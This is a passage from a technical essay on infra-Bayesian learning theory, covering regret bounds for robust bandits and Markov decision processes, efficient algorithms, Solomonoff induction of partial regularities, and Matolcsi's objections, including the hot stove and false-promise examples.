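To derive the bound, let $X_t$ be the growth factor of a true hypothesis's bettor in round $t$, and let $D_t^2$ be the squared distance from the forecast to its credal set. Because $\mu_h$ is the closest distribution in that set, the average of $\sqrt{\bar\mu(y)/\mu_h(y)}$ is at most $1-D_t^2$ under every distribution that the hypothesis allows. Since $1/X_t$ is no larger than this square root,

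$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\frac{1}{X_t}\Big]\;\le\;1-D_t^2\;\le\;e^{-D_t^2}.$$

The quantity $e^{\sum_t D_t^2}/\prod_t X_t$ therefore has an average of at most 1, and by Markov's inequality it is at most $1/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bettor started with $1/(2|\mathcal H|)$ and can never own more than 1, so $\prod_t X_t\le2|\mathcal H|$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_t D_t^2\;\le\;\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

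The same argument applies if we average the distances over the learner's choice of arm, so this is the inaccuracy bound $\beta$. For 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, $\beta$ is 12.2 for any number of rounds.

The pessimistic bettor keeps the optimism $\alpha$ small. In each round, its wealth grows by a factor of $1+\kappa(\text{forecast reward}-\text{actual reward})$, where $\kappa$ is a small stake. Its wealth can at most double, so the forecasts can exceed the actual rewards by at most $(\ln2)/\kappa+\kappa T$ in total. The best $\kappa$ balances these two terms, as with Hedge's learning rate, and gives a bound of $2\sqrt{T\ln2}$. Allowing for random variation in the rewards adds $\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}$. With $\delta=0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, $\alpha$ is about 470.

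Exponential weights for log loss also define a betting market if we divide the weights by their total and treat them as wealth. In each round, a model's wealth changes by the factor $q_i(y)/\bar q(y)$, where $\bar q$ is the Bayesian mixture. Total wealth stays at 1, so no model's wealth can exceed 1, which gives the bound on the mixture's log loss. In the coin example, a Bayesian would multiply the weight of a 0.7 model by 1.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails. The robust estimator's square root weakens these factors much as a learning rate of 1/2 would. Unlike the Bayesian market, the robust estimator also has a pessimistic bettor, and a bettor whose credal set contains the forecast doesn't bet.

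Infinite classes need one more step, which works only with credal sets. The estimator covers the class with finitely many hypotheses and enlarges each one's credal sets to contain those of its neighbours. If the true hypothesis is in the class, one of the enlarged hypotheses is also true.

### Better rates for bandits and Markov decision processes

For linear robust bandits with finitely many outcomes, Appel and Kosoy bound the fuzzy coefficient by a multiple of $(1/S+1)R\sqrt{WZ}\,\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The inaccuracy is of order $Z\ln T$, so $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{Z/T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying the coefficient by $T$ gives a regret bound that is linear in $Z$, compared with $Z^2$ for IUCB. In the doctor's problem, this bound is ten times smaller than IUCB's but still uninformative over any patient's lifetime.

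Their theory also covers robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action has a credal set of rewards and next states. This is equivalent to a zero-sum game with states, so the result of Tian and colleagues applies too. For $T$ episodes with $H$ steps, $N$ states and $A$ actions, the bounds are, up to logarithms:

| Problem | Earlier bound | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear robust bandit | $(1/S+1)\,R\,Z^2\sqrt{WT}$ | $(1/S+1)\,R\,Z\sqrt{WT}$ |
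| Robust Markov decision process | $H^2(NA)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ | $H\sqrt{N^3AT}$ |

One factor of $H$ in the second row comes only from how the two papers scale rewards. If we drop that factor and ignore constants, the new bound is better once $T$ exceeds about $N^7A$, which is about 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions.

The class of all robust Markov decision processes is too large for the estimator to handle directly, so Appel and Kosoy replace each process with a simpler one that makes a prediction for only one recommended action in each state. The prediction is a single inequality about the reward and the next state. The simpler process is true whenever the original is, and low regret under it implies low regret under the original, so the learner can ignore the rest of the original hypothesis.

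### When is efficient learning possible?

Neither IUCB nor the estimator-based learner comes with an efficient implementation. Kosoy and Pathak (October 2026) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for a class of linear robust bandits. In their problem, the arms and the outcomes both form Euclidean balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis has the form

$$Cy+Bx+d=0,$$

where $y$ is the expected outcome of arm $x$, and $B$, $C$ and $d$ are unknown. The condition on $S$ still applies, so the solutions must stay away from tangency to the outcome ball.

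Under the true hypothesis, the vectors $(1,x,y)$ for feasible pairs of arm and expected outcome lie in an unknown linear subspace. The learner represents what it knows about this subspace by an ellipsoid, which starts as a small ball and grows. It works in blocks of $n$ rounds:

1. If some arm has no outcome $y$ for which $(1,x,y)$ lies in the ellipsoid, the learner selects such an arm. Otherwise, it selects the arm with the best worst case over the outcomes in the ellipsoid.
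2. It plays this arm for $n$ rounds and averages the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid in that direction.

A small ellipsoid is optimistic because it leaves out bad outcomes that may be possible. The learner doesn't need to know about those outcomes if the environment never produces them.

Each enlargement at least doubles the determinant of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, so only about $\log n$ blocks can cause one. Such a block may have regret of order $n$. In every other full block, the average outcome was among those the learner had allowed for, so its average reward is at least $V_{h^*}$ minus an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. Up to logarithms, the total regret is of order

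$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

and $n=T^{2/3}$ makes this $T^{2/3}$. With a million rounds, a block has 10,000 rounds and each term is 10,000.

The learner wastes time when an average outcome is clearly outside the ellipsoid long before the block ends. In the improved algorithm, it therefore replaces the hard boundary with a penalty and plays the arm that maximizes

$$\min_y\big\{r(x,y)+\lambda\,\rho(x,y)\big\},$$

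where $\rho(x,y)$ is the squared length of $(1,x,y)$ measured relative to the ellipsoid. Like the penalty for leaving a reference distribution, this allows every outcome but makes the least plausible ones unlikely to determine the worst case.

The learner ends a block of length $m$ as soon as $m\,\rho(x,\bar y)\ge1$. A block's regret is then of order $\lambda+m/\lambda$, and there are about $\log T$ blocks. With $\lambda=\sqrt T$, the total regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, which is optimal because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

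The hardest computation is choosing an arm, which requires maximizing over arms a minimum over outcomes. Convex duality turns the minimum into a maximum, so the learner can maximize over all the variables at once. The resulting problem isn't convex, but it has at most nine quadratic constraints in any dimension, and a known method solves such problems to high precision in polynomial time.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard:

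| Arms | Outcomes | Constraints | Polynomial-time learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | $Cy+Bx+d=0$ | Possible, regret of order $\sqrt T$ |
| Simplex | Ball | Same | Possible, by running EXP3 on the corners |
| Ball | Simplex | Same | NP-hard |
| Polytope | Ball | Same | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | $C$ also depends on $x$ | NP-hard |

In each of the hard cases, finding the best arm is NP-hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. For polytopes, Kosoy and Pathak use a cube of arms with one coordinate $x_i$ between $-1$ and $1$ for each vertex $i$ of a graph. Under their hypothesis, an arm's value rises with $\sum(x_i-x_j)^2$, summed over the graph's edges. At a corner of the cube, this sum is four times the number of edges between vertices with opposite signs. Finding the best arm therefore means splitting the vertices into two groups with as many edges between them as possible,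 which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

The hardness for simplices matters most in practice, because the expected outcome lies in a simplex whenever there are finitely many possible outcomes and each hypothesis constrains their probabilities. Kosoy and Pathak give a class for which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

### What comes from each tradition

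The arm-selection rule in IUCB and the ellipsoid algorithms comes from stochastic bandits. The algorithms choose the arm that looks best under an optimistic reading of the data, and the proofs bound the number of times a worse-than-expected result can provide new information. The logarithmic regret bound that holds when there is a gap also comes from stochastic bandits.

The bounds must hold even if the environment reacts to everything the learner has done, a requirement that comes from adversarial learning. The argument about wealth in the betting market is similar to the proof for exponential weights. EXP3 itself handles finitely many arms.

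IUCB doesn't randomize, although every deterministic learner can have linear regret against the best fixed action. It doesn't need to because its regret is measured against a weaker benchmark, $V_{h^*}$, which already allows the environment's response to depend on the chosen arm. Where randomizing would improve the guarantee, as in a matrix game, each mixed strategy can be treated as a separate arm.

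The robust algorithms also assume realizability, as stochastic bandit algorithms do, but in a weaker form. The class must contain the true hypothesis, though that hypothesis may leave much about the environment unspecified. If no hypothesis in the class is true, the bounds for IUCB and the other robust learners no longer apply, but EXP3's bound against the best fixed action still does.

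## Do infra-Bayesian agents do better when no hypothesis is exactly right?

An agent's hypotheses cannot include an exact description of the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain other agents that are even more complex. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel and Kosoy set a different goal, which is that the agent should behave well as long as its environment has "some easy-to-compute properties that can be exploited". The agent then needs only a true partial description. Theorems show that this works for forecasting. The guarantee for choosing actions is weaker than it sounds, and an agent with low maximin regret can still make some mistakes that EXP3 avoids.

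### Forecasting half of a sequence

Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, as in 11000011, and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. A person would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits. But if a Bayesian's hypotheses are all computable descriptions of the whole sequence, none of them is true.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) proves that a forecaster can learn such regularities. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. In this example, it contains every distribution under which the even bits repeat the odd ones. For any countable list of incomplete models that meet a mild technical condition, some forecaster's predictions converge, with probability 1, to every true model on the list. This holds even if an adversary chooses the odd bits after seeing the forecasts.

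The proof uses a betting market, a forerunner of the robust universal estimator. Each model has gamblers who profit if the model is true and the forecast violates it, and the market limits how much any of them can win. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

When the task is only to predict the next bit, the repeated-bits example is a case of "sleeping experts", an older setting in online learning where an expert may abstain in some rounds. Incomplete models can express more than sleeping experts can. One of Kosoy's examples requires each of three outcomes to have a probability of at least 0.1, which holds for any process seen through a sensor that reports a uniformly random outcome 30% of the time.

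### Can an ideal Bayesian do the same?

Solomonoff induction, the standard ideal of Bayesian prediction, mixes the predictions of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that a normalized version learns every computable rule that fixes some of the bits, whatever the other bits are. Without normalization, the probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output, and on some sequences with repeated bits the probability of the correct bit does not converge to 1.

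Learning can be slow, though. If a program of $k$ bits generates the whole sequence, the predictor's errors add up to at most about $k\ln2$. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that for repeated bits the errors can add up to infinity, even though they tend to zero. The sum of the squared errors is finite, but the paper's bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program that checks the rule.

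Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens if the rule is noisy, for instance if each even bit is 0 with probability 0.8 regardless of the odd bits. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) answers this for a variant of Solomonoff induction, but the question is still open for the ordinary kind. The variant uses a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about the output of programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle randomizes its answer when a definite one would lead to a contradiction. With such an oracle, the predictor is one of its own hypotheses.

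Kusum's proof uses this to build a comparison hypothesis. The hypothesis copies the predictor's forecasts, except that it moves any forecast outside the range allowed by the incomplete model to the nearest allowed value. It is in the predictor's class, so by the usual log-loss guarantee the predictor can do only boundedly worse. If $d_t$ is the distance from the forecast to the allowed range in round $t$, then

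$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t d_t^2\Big]\;\le\;(k+C)\ln 2,$$

where $k$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the ranges and $C$ is a constant. If $k+C$ is 100, the forecast is expected to miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,470 times, however long the sequence.

A Bayesian with a rich enough class can therefore learn some partial regularities without explicitly partial hypotheses. But both kinds of Solomonoff induction are uncomputable, and these results don't cover a Bayesian with a small, practical class.

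### A dominated action with almost no regret

Forecasts alone don't determine what an agent does. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi (2023) tests what low regret implies for an agent's actions when no complete hypothesis is true.

In the first example, an agent picks X or Y in each round and then sees a bit. X has a loss of 0 and Y has a loss of 1, so Y is dominated, meaning it is worse whatever the bit. The agent's hypotheses are ordinary bandits, in which the bits are drawn independently. One possible policy is to play Y as long as the bits follow the pattern 010101... and to play X forever after the first deviation.

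If the bits are fair coin tosses, the pattern soon breaks and the agent plays Y only twice on average. For any other probability of a 1, the average is at most 2.2. The policy therefore has almost no regret under any hypothesis in the class. But if the environment produces 010101..., the agent plays Y forever.

Now let the hypotheses be laws that allow the probability of a 1 to lie anywhere in some range, the same for both actions, and let each 1 add 10 to the agent's loss. (Dividing the losses by 11 and subtracting the results from 1 would turn them into rewards between 0 and 1.) The only law true of 010101... is the one that allows every probability from 0 to 1. Its worst case is a 1 in every round, so it guarantees only that the agent can keep its loss to 10 per round. The policy loses 6 per round on this sequence, which is within the guarantee, although always playing X would lose 5.

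The policy's maximin regret over the whole game is also below 2.2 under every law in this class. To make the agent lose 1 in each round by playing Y, an imaginary opponent would have to show a 0 in every other round, which saves the agent 10. The opponent does better by showing only 1s.

EXP3 avoids this failure. Y's loss is always 1 more than X's, so EXP3's expected regret equals the expected number of times it plays Y. By EXP3's standard bound, that number is at most about 1,830 in 10,000 rounds and 18,300 in a million.

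### How much detail does a law need?

A larger class of laws can rule out such failures. Suppose the bit is 1 in every round whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and 0 in all other rounds. No finite-state machine produces this sequence, so a low-regret agent whose hypotheses are all probabilistic finite-state machines may play Y for as long as it sees the sequence.

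An infra-Bayesian agent can have a law that says only that the bit is 0 in every fourth and every ninth round. Under this law, the opponent has two main options:

- It can show a 1 wherever the law allows, which is in 2/3 of the rounds. The agent then plays X and loses 6.67 per round.
- It can show the square-free sequence. About 60.8% of numbers are square-free, so the bits cost the agent 6.08 per round. If the agent responds by playing Y, its total loss is 7.08.

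The second option is worse for the agent, so a policy that always plays Y on this sequence has a maximin regret of at least 0.41 per round under the law. A low-regret agent therefore cannot always play Y on this sequence.

The guarantee depends on which bits the law fixes. If it fixed only every fourth bit, the opponent could show 1s in 3/4 of the rounds, causing a loss of 7.5, and the failure would again be compatible with low regret. Even the law with both constraints guarantees only a loss of 6.67, so an agent facing the square-free sequence could play Y in up to 59% of rounds. Fixing every twenty-fifth bit as well lowers this limit to 32%. EXP3's bound on how often it plays Y is the same as before and doesn't depend on a law.

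### False promises in Morse code

Low regret is a weaker requirement than being optimal for a prior. Matolcsi notes that a Bayes-optimal agent never plays a dominated action if, under all its hypotheses, actions don't affect the observations, and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability. This guarantee doesn't extend to an agent that thinks its actions might affect the observations.

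Suppose a 1 still means a loss of 10, and the agent's actions never affect the bits. The bits spell out a promise in Morse code that if the agent plays Y until round 1,000, it will see only 0s for the next 1,000 rounds. The agent complies, but the promise is false. A new message contains an apology and the same offer for round 10,000, and so on.

A Bayes-optimal agent keeps complying if hypotheses under which the message is true have a fairly high prior and all the others make such a message very unlikely. After each broken promise, the next message again favours a hypothesis under which it is true. None of these hypotheses involves permanent harm, so the class is learnable.

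The deception ends only when the promised rewards are too far in the future. Matolcsi's agent multiplies the loss in round $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which gives it an effective lifetime of $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds. In round $t$, complying costs 1 now and offers at least an even chance of saving 10 around round $10t$. This is worth it if $5\gamma^{9t}>1$, which holds until about

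$$t=\frac{\ln5}{9(1-\gamma)},$$

or 18% of the agent's lifetime. With a lifetime of 100,000 rounds, the agent falls for the messages until about round 17,900.

An infra-Bayesian agent with a similar prior over laws can make the same mistake. If nothing obliged the opponent to send messages, it would have set more of the bits to 1. So the agent concludes that the law requires the messages, and that the same law requires the opponent to keep its promises. A prior that favours simple laws might prevent this, since a law under which the agent should do the opposite of what the message says is about as simple as one under which the opponent keeps its promises. But a simplicity prior might also prevent a Bayesian from making the mistake.

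EXP3 with the two actions as arms doesn't read the messages, so false ones can't affect its choices, but it would also ignore a true one. If the bits are otherwise fair coin tosses, complying with a true message loses 1,000 and saves about 5,000, but EXP3 would almost never play Y for long enough to benefit.

### The hot stove

In Matolcsi's best-known objection, an agent has learned one law, that a hot stove always burns its hand. It plans for the worst about everything else. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. This good luck outweighs the harm of a burn, so the agent could touch the stove and still do better than its law guarantees. Its regret bound therefore doesn't rule out touching the stove, even though the agent knows that the stove burns.

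The problem is the same as with the sequence 010101.... The maximin value doesn't rise when the agent is lucky, so a lucky agent can make mistakes and still reach it. EXP3's benchmark does rise, because an agent that always played "don't touch" would have had the same sunshine and the same coin. As long as touching the stove doesn't affect anything else, the share of rounds in which EXP3 touches it goes to zero.

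One possible remedy is to add laws under which everything apart from the stove has an average loss of at most $c$, for many values of $c$. Matolcsi objects that such a law has to specify a period for the average. An environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck violates every law with a fixed period, such as one that requires at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds. If the period is the agent's whole life, the law depends on how long the agent lives, which can make a class unlearnable. For example, under one such law the stove burns for half the agent's life and then turns things to gold, so the agent would have to keep getting burned for half its life to test the law.

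In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Kosoy replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, which it must do to learn. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already finished exploring, and that the weather shouldn't affect how it treats a stove it already understands. Kosoy conceded that the regret bound allows the behaviour, but expected natural algorithms to avoid it. For example, an optimistic algorithm touches the stove only if some plausible law makes touching it worthwhile.

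Kosoy then proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true law. With noise, even an unlucky agent sometimes has good luck, so a policy that is careless in those cases isn't optimal. Kosoy withdrew this proposal because two laws can be true at once and have no optimal policy in common. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never be sure that the stove always burns, and may have to keep testing it occasionally.

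I find that this explains occasional touches better than it explains why good weather should permit them.

### What the first experiments tested

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on problems with a few outcomes and no changing state. In one problem, the success probabilities may shift within known ranges, 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, and its regret is at most 0.3 per round, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one corner of the allowed region. A Bayesian agent that always plays arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5 per round.

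These Bayesian agents are weak baselines, and according to the paper, one with a uniform prior over the region would also play arm 2. The comparison doesn't include an adversarial bandit algorithm such as EXP3. Over 10,000 rounds, always playing arm 2 guarantees an expected reward of 4,000. EXP3 guarantees at least 3,833, because its expected reward is at most 167 less than arm 2's. If arm 1 is better throughout, EXP3 learns to play it, while the infra-Bayesian agent never does.

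The second problem is the one in which the better of two arms may carry a small risk of a reward of −1,000. Against a greedy Bayesian, which always picks the arm with the highest expected reward, the infra-Bayesian agent had a lower median regret only when the Bayesian's prior was badly wrong. Thompson sampling with the correct prior had a higher median regret in mostly risky worlds (28.8 against 9.6), but a slightly lower 95th percentile, which is closer to a worst case:

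| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 0.040 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 125 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.650 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 950 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 40 |
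| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.015 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 6.8 |

All the agents had the true world among their hypotheses, so the experiment shows what happens when a prior is badly wrong, not when no hypothesis is correct. EXP3's bound is useless here because the rewards have a range of 1,001 and the runs last only 100 rounds.

The third test is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains \$1, and an opaque box contains \$10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the opaque box earns $10\alpha$ dollars on average and taking both earns $11-10\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.9$, these averages are \$9 and \$2. Taking only the opaque box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and the agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold.

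The agent succeeds because it evaluates whole policies and its model includes how the predictor responds to each. It was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no unknown probabilities to be pessimistic about. EXP3 would fail this test by learning to take both boxes, since that always earns $1 more once the predictor has filled them. It learns to defect against tit-for-tat for the same reason.

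The paper's title says that infra-Bayesian agents "outperform classical RL" in worst-case robustness. The experiments support this on a few small problems, against Bayesian agents with particular priors. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and that its regret still grows linearly.

### Traps

In learning theory, a trap is an action that does irreversible harm. If an agent's first move may ruin all later rounds and the agent can't know in advance which move will, no policy has low regret under every hypothesis.

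Infra-Bayesianism inherits this problem, because every ordinary environment is also a law. Its learning theorems therefore assume there are no traps. For laws with finitely many hidden states, one sufficient condition is that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever the opponent does. The real world doesn't satisfy this condition, since people and machines can be destroyed.

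Adversarial learning doesn't solve the problem either, since EXP3's regret doesn't count such a mistake, and no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory.

An infra-Bayesian or Bayesian agent can still follow its prior, but because it gets no second chance, whether its first move is sensible depends entirely on that prior.

### How strong are the guarantees?

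Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents are "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory. An agent needs a class of laws that are detailed enough to account for most of its good luck, as in the square-free example, but few and simple enough for it to use. Matolcsi doubts that theory can identify such a class, because it is hard to say what class would be realistic for an agent smaller than its environment.

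Kosoy's most substantial answer is that a prior can probably be both rich and tractable. A version of Solomonoff's prior restricted to programs with limited running time is already rich enough, and the only obstacle is that it is hard to compute with. The success of fairly simple deep learning algorithms in many unrelated domains suggests that this obstacle is not fundamental. An agent might also reason about some hypotheses symbolically, without simulating them, as people do.

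This is a reason to expect better guarantees, but it doesn't prove them. A proof would have to show that such a prior always contains a true law whose maximin value is close to what the agent could achieve.
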